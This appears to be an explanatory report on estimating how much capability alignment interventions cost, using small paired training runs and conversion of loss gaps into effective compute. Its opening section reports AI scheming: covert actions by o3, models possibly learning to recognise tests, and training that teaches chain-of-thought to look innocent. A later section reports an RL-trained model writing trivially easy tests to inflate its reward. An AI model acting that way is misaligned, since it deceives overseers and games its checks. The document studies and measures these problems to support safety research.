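# Estimating the Capability Cost of Alignment Interventions Before Full-Scale Training

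## What an alignment intervention can cost, and why estimate it early

A frontier model is one near the limit of what current hardware and its developer's budget allow. Before training one, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has to decide which text the model learns from, which behaviour earns reward, and in what order the training stages come. Some of the options are alignment interventions, which are changes to the data, objective, architecture or training procedure meant to make the model behave as intended. An intervention may also make the model less capable than it would otherwise have been, and that loss is the intervention's capability cost. A frontier run is too expensive to use as an experiment, so a developer that wants to know the capability cost in advance has to estimate it from much smaller runs.

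Suppose the developer's worry is scheming: behaving well in training or testing as a strategy for pursuing other goals later. A scheming model would look fine on exactly the tests that ought to catch it, which makes prevention during training more attractive than a search afterwards. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with the testing organisation Apollo Research, the company used covert actions as a proxy for scheming, meaning that a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Its o3 model took such actions in 13% of cases. Extra training brought the rate down to 0.4%, though OpenAI warned that the models may have become better at recognising tests. Now suppose that the safety team proposes four changes for the next run:

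- Filter the pretraining data, removing from the text that the model learns from any discussion of misbehaving AI or of how people test and monitor AI systems.
- Reward shorter episodes, so that the stretch of activity over which the model collects reward is brief and training gives it less reason to pursue distant outcomes.
- Reward each step that an overseer judges sensible, and ignore how things actually turned out.
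- Keep reward pressure off the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer, so that training does not teach it to make that reasoning look innocent.

The case for each is a hypothesis with some support. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) lists filtering text on alignment and evaluation as a way to limit scheming capabilities, but its experiments concern dangerous knowledge, so the extension to scheming is a guess. Step-by-step approval is the method in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI proposed training guidelines in September 2026 that include keeping graders away from the chain of thought, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express). This is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating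 inadequate processes* recounts how Anthropic mistakenly exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, an error that affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time.

All four could plausibly reduce capability. A filter removes text that would also have taught the model other things. Short episodes give the model less practice at long projects. A developer that never rewards the chain of thought gives up a direct way to improve the reasoning in it. On approved steps, Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent that learns only strategies its overseer understands will miss some very good strategies that the overseer can't understand. They do not recommend the method for today's systems, because they think the risks it guards against are still limited.

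### How developers train a model and measure it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model for use, partly through further training on selected examples and partly through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in subjects like mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

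During pretraining, a language model's only task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss measures its error on this task. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the model's loss is the average over a large body of text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, so a lower loss is better.

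Loss is a precise measure, but people buy models to do useful work. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure something closer to that. MMLU consists of exam-style questions from many subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Training compute is measured in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers used to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts this at six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training text. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, small by current standards, would need about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

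### Leike's three taxes

An alignment tax is any extra cost of an aligned system over an otherwise similar unaligned one. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following models, separated these costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a drop in performance on some capability, caused by alignment, relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort or expense of aligning the model, such as researcher time, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

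Leike's own examples show that these move separately. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, lost ground on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and mixing pretraining data back into the later training recovered most of it. The time tax shrank as well, from about nine months for the GPT-3 pipeline to about three once OpenAI could reuse data and code. The performance tax can even be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. (Leike also suggests pricing it by the extra compute at the time of use that would win the lost performance back.)

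OpenAI's safety measures of 2026 had large costs of the other two kinds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a two-week pause in RL training of models intended for deployment, substantial engineering work on secure research environments, and a monitoring system that adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers (inference means running a model after or outside training). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its new requirements, including structured safety arguments and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, slow its releases. These costs do not by themselves make a model less capable, since a developer could bear them all and still release the same model, only later and at greater expense.

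How large an alignment tax is tolerable depends on how the system will be used. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. For AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory and don't compete with rival products, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable in some cases. The same estimate can therefore support adopting an intervention for one use and rejecting it for another, which is a reason to keep the estimate separate from the judgement about whether the tax is acceptable.

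### The quantity to estimate

The capability cost is a comparison with something that does not happen. On one side is the model that the developer gets with the intervention. On the other is the model that the same developer would have had on the same date and for the same budget, had it left the intervention out. For a safety target *s*, a level of safe behaviour on a stated test, this gives:

capability cost at *s* = performance without the intervention − performance with the intervention at the strength needed to reach *s*

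Each condition excludes a misleading comparison. Leike mentions that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with more conservative safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted, but he adds that the products differed in several other ways. The condition "the same developer" is there because a comparison between developers would mix the effect of the safeguards with the effects of those other differences.

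Budget and date have to match because a developer can reduce one of the three taxes by increasing another. For example, a developer can often recover lost performance with more compute or another month of training, then report a performance tax of zero. A fixed budget rules this out, and any chips used to run a data filter are unavailable for the training run.

The safety target is the condition people most often leave out. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in their training text about AI. They then tested each model with questions that described a scenario and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. On the main set of questions, before post-training, the ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a model whose training text had most discussion of AI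 filtered out, and 9% for a model trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well.

After post-training, the average score on seven capability benchmarks was 0.49 for the ordinary model, 0.48 for the filtered one and 0.45 for the one with added documents. On the benchmarks alone, the filter is the better choice, because it lowers the average by 0.01 instead of 0.04. But if the target is for the model to make misaligned choices on at most 10% of these questions before post-training, the filter does not reach it, so its capability cost at that target is undefined.

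### Why "the score fell two points" is not yet an answer

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in roughly the last tenth of base-model training, and the average score fell from 0.49 to 0.47. That two-point drop may well be a small loss, but most of the developer's question remains open.

The intervention may not have caused all of the drop. Two training runs with the same recipe get slightly different scores because their random starting values and data order differ. Measuring that variation requires repeat runs, but each run takes about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which was too much for the team to repeat. The baseline also had an advantage because earlier researchers had tuned its main source of text on several of the same benchmarks, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores a little.

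The average also hides changes on individual tests. In this variant, MMLU fell by six points, from 0.53 to 0.47, and a test of physical common sense fell by eight, while GSM8K rose by two. The paper describes MMLU as largely consistent across models, which understates that fall. A developer selling a mathematics tutor would judge these results differently from one selling a reference tool.

Then there is the unit. Points on a benchmark have no fixed price. If doubling the training compute would add four points at this level of performance, a loss of two points is like losing 29% of the compute. If doubling would add twenty points, the same loss is worth about 7%. (Both figures assume that the score rises by equal amounts with each doubling.)

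An intervention can even lower a model's training reward while making it more capable, so judging capability by that reward can mistake a gain for a loss. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write trivially easy tests, which raised its measured reward. The model trained on approved steps earned less measured reward but did much better on separate high-quality tests that neither model had written.

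All of these results come from small models. Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models are well behind the frontier, and their post-training did not include RL on checkable problems, which is now common at frontier labs. Separate experiments would be needed to tell whether a two-point loss at this size would become zero or ten points at a thousand times the compute.

### Why the full run comes too late

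A developer who adopts an intervention without first estimating its effect on capability will have no good baseline for judging the finished frontier model. A run on 100,000 chips for two months uses about 144 million chip-hours, some 7,000 times as much as one of the runs in *Alignment Pretraining*, where repeats were already infeasible. A developer does such a run only once, because training a second model without the intervention would double the expense just to get a measurement. The previous generation of model is a poor substitute because its data, size and methods also differed. If the new model disappoints, the intervention is therefore only one of many possible causes.

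Developers have long faced this problem with ordinary design choices. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that extensive model-specific tuning is not feasible for very large runs. OpenAI instead used models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute to predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance, including its final loss. The same approach might apply to alignment interventions, which are also design choices.

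Reversing an intervention is also expensive, though how expensive depends on the intervention. Fully restoring text that a filter removed before pretraining means training again from the start. An intervention near the end of base-model training is far easier to undo. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their added documents from the last tenth of that training, and a developer could try the same on an existing model, compare the results, and go back to the earlier copy. Choices about RL fall in between, since the developer keeps the pretrained model but loses the RL run. A company that discovers a large capability loss after spending the money also has a strong reason to drop the intervention next time, whether or not it was to blame, because the company has a weaker model and its competitors may not have taken a similar loss.

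Some developers now do smaller runs first for safety reasons. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study model behaviour and validate safeguards. The following month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. Small runs of this kind could also yield estimates of capability cost if the developer trained an untreated model alongside each treated one.

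### The chain of estimation

An estimate made before the full run has five steps. The developer first trains small models with and without the intervention and measures the gap in performance at the chosen safety target. It then converts the gap into compute by calculating how much less compute the ordinary recipe would have needed to match the model trained with the intervention. Third, it repeats this at several sizes and extrapolates the trend to the size of the planned run. Fourth, it corrects for what small models cannot show, such as abilities that appear only at larger scale, penalties that arise only in RL, and small losses of reliability that add up over a long task. Finally, it estimates the value lost, because the same loss of compute or benchmark score may matter a great deal or hardly at all to the people who pay for the model.

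## Paired training runs at small scale

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers train two models that differ in one respect and attribute the difference in results to it. To estimate a capability cost, the developer does a baseline run with its ordinary recipe (the data, objective, architecture and settings of a training run) and a treated run with the same recipe plus the intervention. Common design mistakes can produce gaps between the two runs as large as the capability cost itself.

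### Designing the ablation

The developer first picks several model sizes, because a single size cannot show a trend. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 tokens per parameter. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so tripling the parameters multiplies the compute by nine. If each model is three times as large as the one before it, all the smaller models together use about an eighth as much compute as the largest. Repeating runs therefore adds little compute except at the largest sizes.

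At each size, the developer trains both arms with several random seeds, which fix the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes at 14 sizes with three seeds each. This took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, even though they stopped the repeat runs at all but the largest size after a quarter of the training.

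A narrow question can cost far less to answer. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a confirmatory pilot of 67 runs that took 68 GPU hours, in a project whose cloud bill totaled about $360. The team preregistered the pilot, publishing its plan in advance. A developer would do well to preregister too, because someone who chooses benchmarks after seeing the scores can often find a set on which the intervention appears not to reduce capability.

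The developer then tests every model for capability and safety. The safety test has to be one that small models can take. Tice and colleagues used two-choice questions because their models could not handle long tasks with tools, and they added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to the training data so that the models would know the format. Such a test measures which action a model picks between two written options, as a proxy for scheming, which requires a more capable model.

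The last step is to compare the arms at equal safety. Most interventions can be made stronger or weaker, for example by changing the number of added documents or the strictness of a filter. The developer trains treated runs at several strengths, records the safety and capability of each, and compares the baseline with the most capable run that meets the safety target.

### What to hold equal

Two arms cannot match in every respect when the intervention changes the data. Suppose that a filter removes 9% of the text. The developer can respond in several ways, and the answer depends on which it chooses:

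- Train only on what remains. The treated run then uses 9% fewer tokens and 9% less compute, so the gap includes the effect of a shorter run. This overstates the cost for a developer that would spend its full budget either way.
- Repeat some of the remaining text. Tokens and compute now match, but the treated run sees less unique text. This is the right comparison for a developer that has run out of good text.
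- Add fresh text. Tokens, compute and the amount of unique text all match, but the result depends on whether the new text is better than what the filter removed.

Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and they filled the gap by resampling from the rest, which gave 500 billion tokens of which 453.5 billion were unique. So little repetition probably did little harm. A harsh filter on a scarce kind of text would require much more repetition, and the harm from heavy repetition can change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained on a set of Wikipedia-derived text 36 times rather than 24. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions than with 36.

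Replacing the text a filter removes can make the filter appear to leave capability unchanged, or even improve it. When Tice and colleagues combined the filter with added documents about well-behaved AI, the average capability score was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than with the same documents and no filter. The difference may be noise, since each figure comes from one run. It could also arise if the removed text helped less on these benchmarks than the text that replaced it. In that case, the gain has nothing to do with alignment, and the baseline could have had it too.

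To correct for this, the developer can add a control arm in which it deletes an equally large random sample of text and refills the gap in the same way. The difference between the control arm and the filtered arm is the effect of removing the filtered text in particular. A filter on AI discussion should do the most damage to a model's knowledge of AI, but none of the seven benchmarks that Tice and colleagues used concentrates on that. A developer that wants its model to help with safety research should test its knowledge of AI directly.

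Interventions that add data have a similar problem, because generating synthetic documents takes compute. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compares a method for making synthetic text with plain repetition. Both use the same original text, but the synthetic method used about 5.0 times as much total compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 2.6 times as much for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. The definition of capability cost fixes the budget, so the baseline should get the same amount of compute.

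Token counts can also diverge unintentionally. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares teaching a model compassion for animals through documents with teaching it through question-and-answer pairs of similar content. In the question-and-answer arm, the model trained only on the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. These came to about 0.19 million relevant tokens, compared with 5.12 million in the document arm. A difference in results between the arms could come from the format or from the document arm having 27 times as many relevant tokens.

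### Tuning each arm separately

Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Using the same hyperparameters in both runs can put the treated run at a disadvantage, because the developer has usually spent months tuning them for the baseline and the treated run may need different ones. If so, the measured gap includes a loss from poor tuning that would disappear in a frontier run, where engineers would tune for the recipe they had adopted.

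The choice of learning rate can reverse the result of a paired run. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one 125-million-parameter model on a standard web corpus and another on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The standard corpus gave lower loss and better downstream benchmark scores at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

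They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step:

change in validation loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here η is the learning rate, and validation loss is the loss on text held back from training. The quantity *a* measures how closely the step's direction matches the direction that would lower that loss, and *b* measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. In an invented example, text A has a = 1.0 and b = 8, and text B has a = 0.9 and b = 5. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more than B (0.0096 versus about 0.0088), but at η = 0.1, B lowers it more (0.065 versus 0.060).

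Wang and colleagues then tested 23 data recipes in more than 20,000 training runs. They ranked the recipes using small models (70 to 125 million parameters) and again using larger models (774 million and 1 billion parameters) tuned separately for each recipe. The rank correlation between the two orderings was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 when they were trained at much lower rates (1 would mean identical orderings). The researchers recommend training the small models at rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

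This fix works well for choosing between datasets, but not for estimating a capability cost. At such a low learning rate, a model learns too slowly to be useful, so the loss gap shows which of two recipes is better, but not by how much in normally trained models. Safety tests on a barely trained model would also reveal little. The developer has to retune each arm properly, with the same tuning budget, since extra attempts would give the treated run an unfair advantage.

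Retuning at every size would take a lot of compute, and the usual workaround is to transfer settings from small models to large ones. In a network set up the ordinary way, the best learning rate shifts as the layers get wider. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, rescales the starting values and learning rates of different layers according to width, so that the best settings stay roughly constant. A developer can then search for good settings in a narrow model and reuse them in a wide one. But muP transfers settings across width within a single recipe. The recipe with the alignment intervention may have different best settings from the baseline, so the developer still needs to run a separate search for each at the smallest size, and should check the results on at least one larger size.

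### How many pairs a small cost requires

Suppose benchmark scores in each arm vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the intervention lowers the expected score by 0.5 points. If the scores in the two arms vary independently, the difference within one pair has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 points, which is larger than the drop itself. Averaging over *n* pairs divides this standard deviation by √n.

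The usual standard is a test with a 5% false-alarm rate that has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With seed standard deviation σ and true cost δ, this takes

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

pairs. For σ = δ = 0.5 this gives 15.7, so the developer needs 16 pairs, or 32 training runs. (If it has to estimate σ from the same runs, it needs about 18.) Halving the cost to be detected quadruples the number of pairs.

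| True cost (points) | Pairs needed if σ = 0.5 | Pairs needed if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 252 |
| 0.25 | 63 | 1,005 |

The values in the right-hand column are plausible. At 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points between seeds for some recipes on most tasks.

With only three pairs and σ = 0.5, an experiment would miss a real capability loss of 0.5 points about 77% of the time. Finding no significant loss in an experiment of that size is therefore very weak evidence that an intervention does not reduce capability. It is more useful to report the 95% confidence interval, which runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.8 even if the three pairs show an average difference of zero.

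Some ways to reduce noise take less compute than training more models. If an intervention comes late in training, both arms can start from the same partly trained model, which removes the variation from earlier training. Sharing seeds between arms may also help. If the scores in a pair then have a correlation of 0.5, the number of pairs needed falls by half, though that correlation should be measured rather than assumed.

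Choosing less noisy benchmarks and metrics helps too. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting values in ten and the data order in the other ten. The variation between these models closely tracked the variation among the last few checkpoints (saved copies) of a single run, with an R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. A developer can therefore spot a noisy benchmark without training extra models. Averaging a model's score over its last checkpoints also reduces noise, but only noise that arises within a run.

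Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with bits per byte produced much larger gains. Bits per byte is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Even models that get every hard problem wrong can differ in the probability they give to the right answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8, and on GSM8K it rose from 1.2 to 7.0. The metric needs some care with alignment interventions, because a model trained to express itself differently may give the reference answer a lower probability without being any worse at the task.

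### Whether small runs rank recipes as large runs do

A precise measurement on small models is useful only if it carries over to large ones. Most of the direct evidence is about whether the better of two datasets at small scale remains better at larger scale, a simpler question than estimating capability cost. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs for which this holds, and guessing would give 50%.

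Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two recipes would do better at 1 billion parameters, and they were right for about 80% of pairs. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, training the smaller model takes about 2% of the compute needed for the larger one. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes, but none made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size. Results varied widely between tasks. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, was predictable with about 100,000 times less compute than the target runs, but the small models were almost no help on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

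Heineman and colleagues partly explain this variation. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the mean score, and its noise as the relative standard deviation of scores over the last checkpoints. Neither predicted decision accuracy well alone, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79. Using only 16 MMLU subjects with high ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over using the whole test.

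How well small runs agree with large ones depends partly on which large-scale result is treated as correct. Magnusson and colleagues set hyperparameters for every recipe with the same formula, based on model size. Wang and colleagues object that conclusions drawn this way may hold only for those settings, so they tuned their larger models separately for each recipe. They found lower agreement at ordinary learning rates, which suggests that the 80% figure is somewhat too high, although the two studies used different recipes and measures.

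There are stronger reasons to expect small-scale predictions to be less accurate for alignment interventions. The 25 recipes in *DataDecide* include quite different web corpora, while a treated run may differ from its baseline in only 1% of the text. The closer two recipes are, the more easily noise reverses their order. Developers also need more than a correct ranking, since they usually suspect already that the intervention reduces capability and want to know by how much. In addition, a 1-billion-parameter target is itself a small model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish that their results carry over to larger ones. Checking this requires training some larger models. Small paired runs also cannot measure an intervention's effect on abilities that small models lack altogether, because both arms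 score at chance.

### Alignment Pretraining as a full example

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, comes closer than most to the design above. Each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models cost about $35,000 to train. In the main treated run, the team added about 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to 500 billion tokens of web text, and used the same proportion in the next stage. On 1,503 questions for which the team had generated no documents, misaligned choices before post-training fell from 40% to 6%, so the effect extended beyond the scenarios that the documents described.

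A developer needs to compare finished models. For each model, the table gives the share of misaligned choices on the main question set after post-training and the average score on the seven capability benchmarks. For the question set, the instructions described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Treatment | Misaligned choices | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 34% | 0.49 |
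| Filter only | 28% | 0.48 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 0.45 |
| Aligned documents in the last tenth | 14% | 0.47 |
| Aligned documents in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end | 9% | 0.47 |
| Filter, aligned documents throughout | 7% | 0.47 |
| Filter, aligned documents in the last tenth | 13% | 0.48 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 21% | 0.46 |

The best-scoring treatments that keep misaligned choices to at most 10% score 0.47, a capability loss of 0.02. This is half the loss that the run with documents throughout would suggest. With a limit of 15%, the loss is 0.01. These figures are probably a little too low, because picking the best of several noisy runs favours those that did well by chance.

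The team did no repeat runs, so its error bars on misalignment reflect differences in question wording, not differences between seeds. As a rough estimate, if each of the seven capability benchmarks varied independently between seeds by 2 points, the high figure from *DataDecide*, the difference between two averages would have a 95% margin of about 2.1 points. On that assumption, the 4-point loss from adding documents throughout is probably real, and the losses of 1 or 2 points could be chance.

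The model in the last row of the table is an accidental control. It trained on the same amount of synthetic text, but the AI systems in its documents behave badly, and its average fell by 3 points. Most of the 4-point loss therefore seems to come from mixing in this kind of text or from reshuffling the data, and not much from the aligned content. Tice and colleagues suggest both explanations. The losses were also concentrated in certain tests. With aligned documents throughout, ARC Easy fell from 0.85 to 0.74 and the test of physical common sense fell from 0.66 to 0.55, while the score for following instructions did not change.

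Tice and colleagues conclude that alignment pretraining has a "minimal safety tax" that is not an obvious reason to forgo it. This seems right as a judgement about whether the method deserves further work, but it is a loose estimate of the lost capability, since a drop of 11 points on a reasoning test would matter to many customers. The team is optimistic that minor changes to the data mixture would remove most of the loss. That is plausible if a disturbed mixture caused it, but they did not train a model on a rebalanced mixture to check.

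## Converting a performance gap into effective compute

A paired experiment gives the developer a gap in loss or benchmark points, but it is hard to tell from either whether the gap is large. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compare two five-point gains in accuracy. Going from 89% to 94% removes a little under half of the errors, while going from 94.99% to 99.99% removes all but one in 500. Loss has the same problem. A model that guesses at random among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less compute and data than reducing it from 3 to 2.

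Training compute is a more useful unit, because a developer knows what compute costs and how much is available. A run's effective compute is the training compute that a reference recipe would need to reach the same performance. The reference here is the developer's ordinary recipe. The compute penalty is the share of its compute that a treated run effectively loses. If a treated run uses 100 units of compute and the ordinary recipe would have done as well with 80, the penalty is 20%.

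### Where the measure comes from

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress separately from hardware growth by calculating how much compute different image classifiers needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They chose the level of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute to reach that level. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold and algorithms became about 25 times more efficient, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper, and it applies a result about image classification to all large AI experiments.

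Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the idea to single techniques. They looked at improvements that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, and defined the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a technique by this procedure:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C* without the technique. The training should be compute-optimal, so that no smaller amount of compute would give *p*.
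2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained optimally with the same compute *C* and with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach *p\**, again with optimal training.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 means the technique improves performance as much as five times the training compute would. An alignment intervention that reduces capability has a CEG below 1, and its compute penalty is 1 − CEG. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a CEG above 5 on the benchmarks they examined, so a 20% penalty is small compared with the effect of one good technique in its own domain.

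They worked from other people's published results and ran no experiments of their own, so they could often give only a lower bound. A developer with its own paired runs can do better because both runs in a pair come from the same model family. To carry out the third step, though, it still needs to know how the ordinary recipe's performance changes with compute.

### From a loss ratio to a penalty

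Suppose that the baseline recipe follows a power law:

L(C) = aC^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and a is a constant. The scaling exponent b sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The treated run also uses compute C, but its loss is r times the baseline's. To find the equivalent compute C′, set the baseline curve equal to the treated loss:

aC′^(−b) = r · aC^(−b)

The constant cancels, and solving for C′ gives

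C′ = C · r^(−1/b)

so the compute penalty is 1 − r^(−1/b).

If a treated run's loss is 1% higher than the baseline's, then r = 1.01. With b = 0.05, C′ is 0.82C and the penalty is 18%. With b = 0.10, the penalty is about 9.5%. The penalty is larger when b is smaller because it takes more compute to lower the loss by 1%. For small gaps, the penalty is roughly the percentage rise in loss divided by b.

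This law has the loss falling towards zero as compute grows, which can't be right for text. Nobody can predict every next word, however good the model. A more realistic law therefore includes an irreducible loss E, a floor that no amount of compute removes:

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

Only the part of the loss above the floor responds to compute, so the ratio in the formula has to be a ratio of those parts:

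C′ = C · [(rL − E) / (L − E)]^(−1/b)

Suppose the baseline's loss is 2.00, the floor is 1.70 and b = 0.15. A 1% rise takes the loss to 2.02. The part above the floor then rises by 6.7%, from 0.30 to 0.32, and the penalty is about 35%.

The measured gap is the same in every row below. Only the assumed baseline curve differs.

| Assumed curve through a loss of 2.00 | Penalty for a 1% higher loss |
|---|---|
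| No floor, b = 0.10 | 9.5% |
| No floor, b = 0.05 | 18% |
| Floor of 1.60, b = 0.15 | 28% |
| Floor of 1.70, b = 0.15 | 35% |
| Floor of 1.80, b = 0.15 | 47% |

Error in measuring the gap can matter much less than the choice of curve. If the true gap were 0.9% or 1.1% instead of 1%, the 18% in the second row would become 16% or 20%. A developer could spend a great deal on repeat runs to measure the gap precisely and still get a compute estimate that is wrong by a factor of two or more because it assumed the wrong curve.

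For a small gap, the developer only needs to know how steep the baseline curve is near the treated run, and a few extra baseline runs will show that. A single baseline run with half the compute would have a loss of about 2.14 with no floor and b = 0.10, about 2.07 with no floor and b = 0.05, and about 2.03 with a floor of 1.70 and b = 0.15. These losses are easy to tell apart. Baseline runs at, for example, 50%, 70% and 85% of the compute would let the developer estimate the equivalent compute by interpolation, with hardly any assumption about the shape of the law. This works at small scale, where the extra runs take little compute.

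Those extra runs have to be complete runs. Matching the treated model's loss to a checkpoint from a single baseline run would save money, but it can underestimate the penalty. Shilov and colleagues make a comparison of this kind in a side experiment that removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. On English, their model's final loss was about the same as that of a model trained on filtered text 80% of the way through its training. This suggests a penalty of 20%, but the true penalty is probably larger. The learning rate falls towards the end of these runs, which usually lowers the loss, and a checkpoint at 80% has not had the full benefit. A complete run with 80% of the compute would have reached a lower loss, so less compute would have been enough to match their model.

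Hernandez and Brown had a similar problem. Many of their networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass through the data because the learning rate dropped tenfold then. Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final performance. The choice of target also matters. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy, 0.3 points below the target, after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

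### Catching up, and how long it takes

The extra compute needed to offset a penalty is always a larger percentage than the penalty itself, which is the share of the developer's compute that is lost. With a 20% penalty, 100 units of compute give the same performance as 80 units without it. To match 100 units without the penalty, the developer needs 100/0.8 = 125 units, or 25% more. In general, it needs 1/(1 − p) times as much compute, where p is the penalty. A 35% penalty requires 54% more compute, and a 50% penalty requires 100% more.

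This holds only if the multiplier stays the same as compute grows. Davidson and colleagues note that compute-equivalent gain has two equally valid definitions: the extra compute a model without the technique would need to match one with it, or the compute a developer can save by using the technique while keeping performance the same. The two agree when the gain is the same at every scale and can differ otherwise. For an alignment intervention, the penalty is how much less compute the baseline would need to match the treated run, and the catch-up compute is how much more the treated model would need to match the baseline. Small runs can measure both, but a developer who has trained the treated model at only one size has measured just the penalty.

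A penalty can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose that the developer's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, counting both bigger runs and better algorithms. It catches up with where it would have been after t years, where g^t = 1/(1 − p), so

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln g

| Compute penalty | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 days | 8 days |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
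| 35% | 4.7 months | 2.2 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 12 months |

The growth rates in this table are assumptions. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 7.5 million works out at about 14-fold growth a year from 2012 to 2018, which would make a 20% penalty equivalent to a month's delay. That growth started from very small runs, so it is a poor guide to any later period. A developer should use the growth in its own plans, because the comparison is with the model it would otherwise have had. Compute also arrives in large steps, when a new data centre opens, so the real delay could be close to zero or last until the next one opens.

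When compute grows quickly, even a substantial penalty amounts to a delay of weeks or months, which managers may find easier to weigh than a change in the third digit of a loss. If the developer keeps using the intervention and the penalty stays constant, every later model is delayed by the same amount of time.

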